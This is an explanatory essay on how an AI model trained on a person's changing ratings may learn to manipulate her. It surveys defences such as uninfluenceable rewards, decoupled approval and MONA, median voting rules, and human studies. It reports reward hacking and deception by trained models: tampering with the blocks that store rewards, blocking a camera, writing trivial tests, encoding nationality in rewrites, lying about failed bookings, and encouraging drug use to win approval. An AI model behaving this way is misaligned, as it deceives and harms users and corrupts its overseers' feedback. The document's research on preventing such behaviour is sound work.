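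Some rules are still worse than others by the selves' own standards. Maximizing real-time reward, for example, can require influence that every self opposes. The selves may also agree on a rule if they dislike what happens without one. In the savings game with a very small cost of lying, both would prefer saving any amount between €100 and €900 to losing 25 each. For any amount below €400 or above €600, some other amount would suit both better, so unanimity narrows the choice to between €400 and €600.

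Within the range, each extra euro pleases October Nora and disappoints April Nora, so requiring both to agree cannot narrow it further. The range also depends on the fallback. If the selves would otherwise save €500 and lose only 1 each, €500 is the only amount that both would accept. Carroll and colleagues use an AI that does nothing as their fallback, and someone has to decide that this is the right comparison.

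## Which ways of setting rewards remove the incentive to manipulate?

Whichever rule a developer uses to combine Nora's evaluations, the assistant may gain by changing her mind, and her selves may gain by misreporting what they think. A remedy for one problem often does nothing about the other.

### Rewards an AI can discover but not alter

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies the AI's incentive through the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child earns 10 by adopting the banker's reward function and 1 by adopting the doctor's, so the child does better if the parent answers "banker".

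They call a way of learning rewards *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward depends only on facts about the world, which the learner can discover but not alter. They call it *unriggable* if the learner can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Formally, for any history $h$ so far, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid h,\pi)\,e(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $h_n$ is a complete history, and $e(h_n)$ is the average of the reward functions the learner might hold after it, weighted by their probabilities. Which property the child's question has depends on what the child believes about the parents.

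| What the child believes | What choosing a parent changes | Property |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | The answer, if the parents disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

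In the last case, the child learns nothing by asking and chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her and gets a reward of 9, although asking her is the worse choice under either function.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same chances of each observation and the same average reward function after every history, so a learner would behave the same way under both. But in the uninfluenceable counterpart, the facts may have to define some odd rewards. In the second case in the table, if both parents would say "banker", the true reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they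 would disagree, it is half the banker's plus half the doctor's. Once the mother has said "banker", these two possibilities are equally likely, and they average to the banker's reward.

Unriggability alone is therefore weak protection. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins instead. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a White victory, so the process is unriggable. But the agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

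Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any process uninfluenceable. A developer can safely tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. If someone will write the reward an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. The instruction becomes safe again if it refers to the reward that someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor". An ordinary learner counted each career as half correct until it asked them, so it never asked and pursued the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own count but −0.1 by the correct reward. A learner that used the counterfactual answer earned 0.9.

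For Nora, the counterfactual reward would be the rating she would have given in December if the assistant had left her alone, as in natural-shifts reward. This gives the assistant no reason to influence her opinions, but it may also ignore her corrections. If her wrist hurts only because the assistant planned ten hours of practice a week, her complaint doesn't count, because she wouldn't have made it without the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to settle a great deal in advance.

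### When the questions decide the answer

Another way to make learning uninfluenceable is to treat everything Nora says as evidence about fixed values, as an assistance game does. In theory, her answers then help the assistant only by giving it information about those values. But the assistant also chooses what to ask, and its choice can determine what it concludes about them.

In an example from an online discussion of assistance games, Nora's preferences are circular. Offered two treats, she picks cinema over concerts, concerts over restaurants, and restaurants over cinema. Offered all three, she picks restaurants half the time, concerts a third of the time, and cinema otherwise. The assistant believes that cinema is worth nothing to her, and that either concerts are worth 10 and restaurants 5, or the reverse. Showing her all three options carries a penalty of 1, so the assistant shows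 her only concerts and restaurants. She picks concerts, and the assistant becomes confident that she likes concerts best. If it had offered all three, it would probably have concluded that she likes restaurants best.

*Biased reward-learning in CIRL* states the objection formally for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the basic assistance game. Suppose the robot's first action determines which of two reward functions the person will then pursue. In theory, the person had one compound reward all along, "the first if the robot does this, and the second otherwise", and the robot only updates its beliefs about it. In practice, the robot picks whichever of the two reward functions is easier to satisfy. A developer could rescale them so that neither is easier, but would first have to identify which rewards are compound, and one can write any reward as a compound of others.

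These failings matter because the assistant in the example becomes confident in an answer that its own question produced. One reader thought they were minor, since an AI can hardly work out what someone wants if she doesn't know herself. That is fair, but it would only excuse the assistant for staying uncertain.

### Planning by the present reward function

An assistant could also judge its plans by the reward function it has now, even if Nora may change that function later. Everitt and Hutter test this idea in a small grid where a robot should bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the robot passes a user who corrects the function. Switches in the grid also change what the function rewards. An ordinary learner flips the switches until the function rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

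A robot that judges the future by its present reward function gains nothing from the switches. If its plans allow for a change in that function, it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it collecting rocks. If it plans as though the function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, who corrects it, and it then collects diamonds. This indifference may not hold if, for example, people would cooperate more with a robot that had a different reward function, because the robot would then have a reason to change its own.

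Suppose Nora asks for ten hours of cello in January. An assistant of the first kind might steer her away from friends who would tell her to cut down. An assistant of the second kind wouldn't, but it plans as though she will want ten hours all year, so it might buy a year of non-refundable lessons because they are cheaper. It accepts her corrections but doesn't prepare for them. Everitt and Hutter's robot has the same weakness. It may carry rocks to the goal area, then remove them later to make room for diamonds.

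This second design also removes the selves' reason to lie, as long as neither can restrict the other's options. In the savings game, the assistant would save €400 a month while April Nora's report was the latest, and €600 a month after October Nora reported. Neither report would affect the other self's months. Monthly savings would still average €500, but each self would lose 0 in her own months and 4 in the other's, for an average of 2. If the assistant saved €500 every month, each would lose only 1.

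### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action that affects the evaluator from the action she evaluates. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks her to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

For example, suppose a good dinner raises every rating Nora gives that evening by 3. Without this effect, she would rate a quiet evening 6 and a dinner 5. An assistant that asks about the evening she has just had will get a 6 for quiet evenings and an 8 for dinners, so it learns to arrange dinners. With decoupled approval, if it arranges dinners on a share $p$ of evenings, quiet evenings get an average rating of $6+3p$ and dinners get $5+3p$, so quiet evenings stay 1 point ahead for any $p$.

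Uesato and colleagues prove that, in expectation, their main algorithm learns exactly what it would learn from honest ratings, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. They think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions specifically raise their own ratings. Bob's conspiracy theories are an example. The proof therefore applies when Nora's good mood raises all her ratings equally, but not when her values change.

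The method was tested in a three-dimensional game where an agent collects apples. The game stored each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
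| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is presumably accidental. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

Decoupled approval reduced the agent's ability only slightly in this game, but training took about 100 million steps, and the approval came from a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. A human evaluator would have to predict the long-term effects of actions that the agent never took.

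### No credit for later reward

Much of the improvement in that game came from having the agent optimise each action for immediate approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this idea. In state $s$, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the reward it earns immediately and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Unlike a purely myopic agent, it can learn to take steps towards a distant goal, but only steps whose value the overseer can see. It gets no credit for rewards that arrive after later actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it therefore has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it can still gain by influencing the approval of its current action.

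"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on a separate set of good ones.

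In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. In one case, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The third setting was a grid where a robot was meant to push one box into a hole. An agent with ordinary training blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent did not.

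The first result may be partly due to the grader. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told Filan that the grader's instructions mentioned only correctness, but that the grader probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests. If it had scored trivial tests just as highly, MONA would not have trained the model away from them.

The approval also has to be a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decision that a frozen copy of the model would go on to make, the model in the loan setting again learned to hint at nationality. So an assistant trained this way should be rewarded for a January plan according to Nora's judgement of it in January, not her verdict in December on how it turned out. It then has no reason to make her easy to please in December. Nora needn't be stuck with the January plan, since she can disapprove of similar plans once her wrist hurts. Her later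 approval doesn't add to the reward for the January action, so letting her learn doesn't bring the incentive back.

Using MONA means giving up strategies whose value no overseer can see in advance. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought posed limited risks.

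It also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step, such as a flattering answer. Filan raises a subtler problem, which he credits to the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer imagines the rest and approves, without realising that the book will turn into propaganda for AI. Her approval still rewards the long-term plan.

### A rule under which selves can afford to be honest

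An assistant that combines reports from several selves can remove their incentive to lie by changing how it combines them. In the savings game, it averaged the reports, so each self could pull the result her way by exaggerating. It could instead take the median, or middle value, of April Nora's report, October Nora's report and a fixed value of 5.

Honest reports of 4 and 6 still give 5. April Nora would like to save less, but the middle value remains 5 if she reports 0 or −100. If she reports more than 5, the amount goes up. October Nora can't gain by exaggerating either.

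Honesty is best for April Nora even if October Nora lies. If October Nora reports $y$, April Nora can only get amounts between $y$ and 5, and an honest report gets her the one closest to her ideal. For instance, if October Nora says 3, April Nora can get her ideal of 4 by saying 4. Honesty is best as long as each self likes an amount less the further it is from her ideal in either direction, a condition called *single-peakedness*. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules of this kind work for any number of people with such preferences.

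The drawback is the fixed value. If April Nora's ideal were 0, the assistant would still save 5, and the selves' losses would add up to 26 instead of 18 at the midpoint. With the original ideals and a fixed value of 4, April Nora would get everything she wanted. By choosing the fixed value, the developer therefore still helps to settle the dispute, as with the limits on the cello form. But the selves now report their real ideals, so the developer can see what they disagree about.

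This works for amounts of money because they have a middle value, which evening classes don't. Suppose each self ranks choir, climbing and drawing, and the assistant gives 2 points to her first choice and 1 to her second. April Nora's honest ranking is choir, climbing, drawing, and October Nora's is climbing, choir, drawing, so choir and climbing tie with 3 points each. April Nora can make choir win by ranking climbing last. But if October Nora also ranks choir last, all three classes get 2 points, and the assistant may book drawing, which both selves like least.

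*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that RLHF can implicitly use a scoring system called the Borda count when people's answers depend on things the reward model can't see. That work also shows that annotators can gain by misreporting in that case.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule doesn't involve chance, can select any of at least three options, and accepts every possible ranking, then either it always gives one particular person her first choice or someone can sometimes gain by lying. This result doesn't apply to the median rule, which only has to accept rankings that fit single-peaked preferences. For example, nobody with such preferences and an ideal of 4 would rather save 8 than 5.

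### Strategyproof feedback, from many people to one

A rule is *strategyproof* if honesty is always a best response. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result to show that strategyproof training with $k$ evaluators can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. To do better, they restrict the problem and use a method that estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. The method allows for errors in these estimates by choosing the policy that does best in the worst case.

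This works only if the AI can adjust each feature independently. Suppose instead that Nora has twelve free hours a week to split among cello, friends and exercise. One self wants 10, 1 and 1 hours, another wants 1, 10 and 1, and the developer's fixed plan is 1, 1 and 10. The median is one hour for each activity, which leaves nine hours unplanned. A second rule is needed to allocate those hours, and it may give the selves a new reason to lie.

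Kleine Buening and colleagues prove an upper bound on what anyone can gain by lying. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of examples each person rates, so four times as many ratings halve it. But their bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one also includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $k$ is the number of people. With two selves, that term would stay the same however many ratings Nora gave. The usual median of two numbers is also their average, the rule that made her selves exaggerate, so a developer would have to include a fixed third value.

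According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), every strategyproof rule gives each participant a menu of possible AI behaviours, determined by the other participants' reports, and picks the one that participant likes best. In the savings game with the median rule, April Nora's menu is the range between October Nora's report and 5.

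One simple kind of strategyproof rule is a *random dictatorship*, in which chance decides whose wishes the AI follows. If a coin toss decided between Nora's two ideals each month, the average result would be the same as when her selves take turns, with €500 saved and a loss of 2 for each self.

The other kind holds a separate vote on each decision and counts only which option each participant prefers, so nobody can exaggerate. But a self who would be miserable counts no more than one who slightly prefers the alternative. The proof also assumes that the value of one decision doesn't depend on the others. For example, Nora might like a concert on Friday or on Saturday but not on both, so she could have a reason to vote against one she would enjoy.

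These theorems apply to any players with fixed preferences, whether different people or one person's selves. But a person's preferences can change between reports, and the rule may help to change them. Suppose the assistant saves whatever April Nora asks until October, then applies the median rule with a fixed value of 5 from then on. If she honestly says 4, October Nora will want 6, and the assistant will save 5. If she says 2, six months of freer spending will leave October Nora wanting only 4.5, and the assistant will save 4.5. By lying, April Nora loses 4 in each of the first six months but 0.75 less in each later month, so she gains overall if the arrangement lasts more than 32 months after October.

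Payments don't carry over well either. Some proposals for RLHF charge or pay people so that honesty is in their interest, but Nora's earlier and later selves share a bank account, so charging or paying one affects both.

A self may not have a settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that annotators' inconsistency in two datasets is systematically biased in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a self's answer depends on how the assistant words a question, her answer will still depend on the wording under a rule that rewards her for answering truthfully.

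The median rule therefore suits an adjustable number, such as a savings rate, about which each self has a stable opinion. Its guarantees are much weaker for choices like a career or a course of therapy, which may change the self who reports next.

### Commitments, deadlines and bargains

Nora could also restrict who may revise an evaluation and when. Binding the assistant to her January evaluation has the same drawback as initial reward, because she can't correct the plan when her wrist starts to hurt. She could list exceptions in advance, but they would cover only the mistakes she thought of.

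A waiting period is less rigid. If every change takes effect after a week, Nora can't sell her cello while drunk, but she can still fix a bad plan without waiting long. It doesn't settle lasting disagreements, though. A week later, December Nora will still want two hours of practice, and the change will go through.

Nora might instead commit to a way of responding, as the user does in Shirali's model. Suppose distracting music keeps her listening for 30 minutes on average and calm music for 20. An algorithm that maximises listening time will play calm music only if she accepts the distracting kind less than two-thirds of the time. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead she needs to look. If the habit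 is a mistake, she can drop it more easily than a contract, although the algorithm will then have to learn her new habit.

One option is to set a deadline after which nobody can revise the reward for an action. Once the deadline passes, the assistant can't gain by changing Nora's opinion of that action, and her later selves can't use its reward to influence earlier plans. Until then, both incentives remain. An earlier deadline shortens this period, but more mistakes then come to light too late to change the reward. If half of all mistakes come to light in the first month, and half of the remaining ones each month after that, a one-month deadline misses half of all mistakes and a three-month deadline misses an eighth.

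The damage is smaller if the deadline covers only the reward for the old action. In March, Nora can't withdraw her praise for January's plan, but she can give the next plan a low rating or tell the assistant never to schedule more than five hours. The undeserved praise stays in the training data, where newer ratings have to outweigh it.

A deadline also lets someone report last. This is an advantage when the assistant averages the reports, but not when it uses the median rule, so the deadline and the median rule work better together.

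Both selves can prefer a deal to an escalation, but an assistant that bargains on their behalf gives them a new reason to lie, unless it already knows their ideals. Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. With the very small cost of lying from the savings game, each self loses 25 if they fail to agree. For ideals of 4 and 6, Nash's solution is to save €500, and each self gains 24. But if April Nora tells the assistant that her ideal is 2, and it still counts 25 as the loss without a deal, it will choose €400, her true ideal.

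The selves also never meet, so an agreement between them needs some way to last. If they return every year, the threat that each will start exaggerating again may be enough to sustain it. To avoid locking in a mistake, they could agree that a change takes effect once Nora has approved it in both April and October. If she lost her job, both selves would probably want to save less, so they would change the deal. But if only October Nora thought the deal was a mistake, April Nora could block the change.

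Even a change that both selves want could take six months, which is too long for a sore wrist. So either self would need the power to stop a plan at once, even if both had to agree on its replacement. But then each could threaten to stop a plan to get a better deal, and the strength of that threat would depend on what the assistant did in the meantime.

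## What do studies of people and AI systems show?

In the examples, Nora's selves disagree, her assistant can change her mind, and she distorts her ratings to steer it. Researchers have looked for each of these behaviors in real people, though nearly always separately, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

People often rate an adviser before they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this in *RLHS* (2025) with a chatbot that gives shopping advice. A customer might want the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop sells three televisions, and only the chatbot can see their features. The customer asks questions, buys a television or leaves, and then rates the service.

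The researchers also scored the customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one case, two televisions had 8K resolution, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the more expensive one would have scored 0.77. A third television cost $1,010, and the chatbot had no information about its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said it also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

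That customer was a language model, as were all the customers in training. As the researchers trained the chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the customers' real scores fell below zero. They then tried *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), in which the customer rates the chatbot only after seeing a model's simulation of the purchase's outcome. With RLHS, both the ratings and the real scores rose.

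Finally, 200 people tried the chatbots, half using each kind. They gave one rating right after their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
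| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 probably understates the buyers' disappointment, because the ratings include people who bought nothing and so had learned nothing new when they rated again.

However, the whole session took about five minutes, and the researchers told each participant which feature to look for. Participants therefore had the same goal and more information when they gave the later rating, so it was almost bound to be more accurate. The chatbot could mislead people about a television, but it had no chance to persuade them that they had never wanted 8K resolution. The study is good evidence for letting Nora revise a rating when she discovers a fact, such as a sore wrist. It doesn't test whether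 Nora's December rating should be final once the assistant's plan has changed her standards.

### How much of a changed rating is noise?

People also contradict their earlier ratings when they have learned nothing new. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their original choices. They chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

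People could reverse about a third of their choices after three days even if their preferences stayed the same. If each person picks the answer they like less a fifth of the time, both choices will match their preference 64% of the time and both will go against it 4% of the time, so the two choices will agree in 68% of comparisons. This calculation ignores the option of rating the answers "about the same". People were especially inconsistent when they had called an answer only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the clearer choices.

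Raters can be more consistent when the question depends less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. Out of 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same score 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compares pairs of scores that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbots. About 20% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

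The researchers then examined 44 pairs with identical content but scores that differed by 15 points or more. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of these, had formed an opinion on the spot in 14, and had misunderstood or misread the task in four. Only one looked like a genuine view that was still forming. They based these judgements partly on the content, assuming that nobody has a deep opinion about a greeting. Carelessness may also explain some of the differences, although they report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

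The clearest sign of changing standards comes from one annotator in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), who rated a set of images and then rated some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the changes were by one step, and the researchers think the annotator had become more critical of errors in how the images represented people. A result from one annotator doesn't show how common such changes are.

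An assistant that treated every changed rating as coming from a new self would therefore invent conflicts that Nora doesn't have. A developer could tell noise from drift by repeating some questions at different intervals. If she only makes mistakes, her answers will agree as often six months apart as three days apart, but if her standards drift, agreement will fall as the interval grows.

### Training on users' approval

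Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that an AI can learn to manipulate its evaluators without anyone intending it. They trained fairly small language models in rounds. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the researchers retrained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

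Although the models had already had safety training, they learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, for instance, a model told users their booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error. A model acting as a therapist encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and treated everyone else well. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

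In most of these cases, the model exploits weaknesses the user already has. In one setting, which is closer to the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If she tries it, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it. The researchers call this setup unrealistic.

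They also tried mixing safety examples into the training data, but this did little to stop the harmful therapy, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. For example, the booking model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them.

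Language models played all the users, so the experiments show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how common they are. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm than training over one or two. None of the results show an assistant preparing months ahead for a rating. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long-term training improve.

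### What AI does to real people's judgement

Experiments show that an AI's answers can change how people see their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a chatbot that took their side, and the others to one that did not. The first group rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" afterwards and were about 10% less willing to make amends.

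The researchers also ran two experiments with imagined quarrels, for a total of 2,405 participants. The effects on judgement were larger in these two, and across all three experiments people rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also more willing to use the chatbot again.

Suppose Nora tells her assistant that she missed a friend's birthday to practise the cello. If the assistant says she made the right choice, she will probably become more confident that she did and rate the answer more highly. A developer who trains the assistant on her rating then rewards it for an answer that changed her mind.

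The experiments don't establish that people rated the chatbot more highly *because* it had changed their minds. People may enjoy hearing that they are right, and might have rated the answer just as highly if it hadn't changed their minds. Participants also answered right after a single reading or conversation, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. The experiments compared approval with disapproval, because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Criticism may therefore have caused part of the difference by making people humbler.

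People may also accept an AI's advice without being persuaded by its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday choices between helping themselves and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but the same advice changed their judgements just as much when they thought it came from an AI. In another of the paper's studies, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. So if Nora changes a rating after talking to her assistant, the developer can't assume she considered its arguments and agreed with them.

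Landes and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%. The effect had not changed significantly two months later. This is the reverse of Bob's story, and most people would call it correction. A developer who prevented all lasting influence would also prevent corrections like this one.

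The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

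In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. In other conversations, some users later regretted sending messages that the AI wrote for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". These findings therefore don't show the same person first approving and later regretting. But people who regret following advice may never go back and tell the chatbot, so a developer who relies on ratings could easily miss their later evaluations.

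An AI's predictions can also influence people. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people played a version of Newcomb's problem five times. Unknown to the players, the AI always predicted one box for some of them and both boxes for the others. The two groups' behaviour diverged over the five rounds. In the group where the AI always predicted both boxes, its accuracy rose because players increasingly took both.

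This resembles the forecasts that made Nora enjoy her practice more. But ordinary learning may explain part of it, because in the usual version of the game, if the AI expects a player to take both boxes, the player gets nothing by taking only the sealed one. The experiment also involved choices, not evaluations.

### People who change their feedback to teach an AI

The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues also tested whether people act differently when they have something to gain. The researchers told half the participants they would get personal recommendations at the end. The songs in the test didn't depend on what anyone did, so any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from what people believed.

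Participants who expected recommendations pressed "like" or "dislike" 3.6 more times on average. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

People who press the buttons more often may just be giving the algorithm better information rather than misleading it. If people were choosing their signals carefully, the description of the algorithm should also have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. The evidence for misleading feedback comes mainly from the survey afterwards, in which nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored things they liked so that the algorithm wouldn't show them too many more.

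People will also give up money to shape an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. According to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each and payouts between $1 and $6.

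Participants who knew their choices would train an AI changed those choices to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. In an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool described people giving up money for this purpose. January Nora's exaggeration is similar, except that she is steering the assistant against Nora at another time.

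The researchers later invited people to play again and told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before kept playing as if they were still training it. Their earlier strategy had become a habit, so it influenced their later choices without an AI passing on the influence. If the same happened with ratings, a developer who replaced the average with the median rule might not get honest answers straight away. Nora, for example, might keep asking for eighteen hours long after she had stopped gaining from it.

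### Binding a later self

The listeners and players in these experiments were trying to teach an AI something, and nothing suggests that they were working against their later selves. Evidence that people do that comes from economics. In a 2006 study, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin had a bank in the Philippines offer some customers an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of those offered one opened it.

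Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found something similar in 2002 when they let students set their own binding deadlines for three papers. Many chose dates well before the end of the course, even though they would lose marks for missing them and the only benefit was the pressure to start.

Most of the bank's customers turned the account down, but they may still have had a conflict with their later selves. Some may not have foreseen it, and others may have wanted to keep their options open, as Strotz suggested.

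In both studies, the earlier self restricts the later one. A later self can't go back and lock up money that an earlier self has spent. The closest thing to influence in both directions is in Cen and colleagues' survey, where some people kept separate accounts for different moods. Moods recur, like April Nora and October Nora, so each can come both before and after the other. But the survey doesn't show people giving false ratings in one mood to counteract another.

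### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have observed one person's earlier and later selves giving best responses to each other through an AI. The cycles and escalation depend on this behavior, and the other findings don't show that it occurs. A person may change her mind, be open to influence and know how to train an algorithm without ever thinking of her later self as an opponent.

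An experiment could test it with people whose wishes change on a regular schedule. Suppose 100 people want to exercise more when they plan on Sunday than they do on Thursday evening. Every Sunday and Thursday for ten weeks, each person tells an assistant how many hours of exercise to book. The assistant books the average of their latest Sunday and Thursday figures, and they lose a deposit if they don't turn up.

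The researchers would need to know what each self really wants, so they could also ask for a private figure at every session. The assistant would normally ignore this figure, but in one week out of ten, chosen at random, it would book exactly the private figure from one of that week's sessions. A participant does best to give her private figure honestly, because it matters only when it alone decides the plan. The gap between that figure and the one she reports for averaging would show how much she exaggerates.

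Exaggeration alone wouldn't prove that she is responding to her other self. To test for this, the assistant could announce, before each report, a random whole number between −2 and 2 that it will add to her other self's latest figure. Someone who reports honestly would ignore the number, while someone who gives a best response would cancel it, for example by asking for two hours less when the assistant adds two. In the savings game's terms, the slope of a best response would be −1, instead of the 0 expected from honest reporting.

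With 2,000 reports that otherwise vary by about three hours, the standard error of the average slope would be about 0.05, so the researchers could detect the effect even if people cancelled only a fifth of each change.

Researchers could repeat the test with a median rule, under which neither self gains by exaggerating. If the effect disappeared, that would be good evidence that the averaging had caused it. If it persisted, habit or confusion would be a more likely explanation.

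Another comparison could test whether the AI influences people. One assistant would use the ratings to learn which messages to show participants before they report, and another would choose messages at random. If the private figures from Sunday and Thursday moved closer together only with the learning assistant, that assistant would have changed what people wanted, or at least what they honestly said they wanted. Asking again a few months later would show whether the change lasted.

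Even a clear result would apply mainly to conflicts that recur every few days, which give people plenty of practice at outmanoeuvring their Thursday selves. It would apply less well to January Nora, who gets only one try a year.
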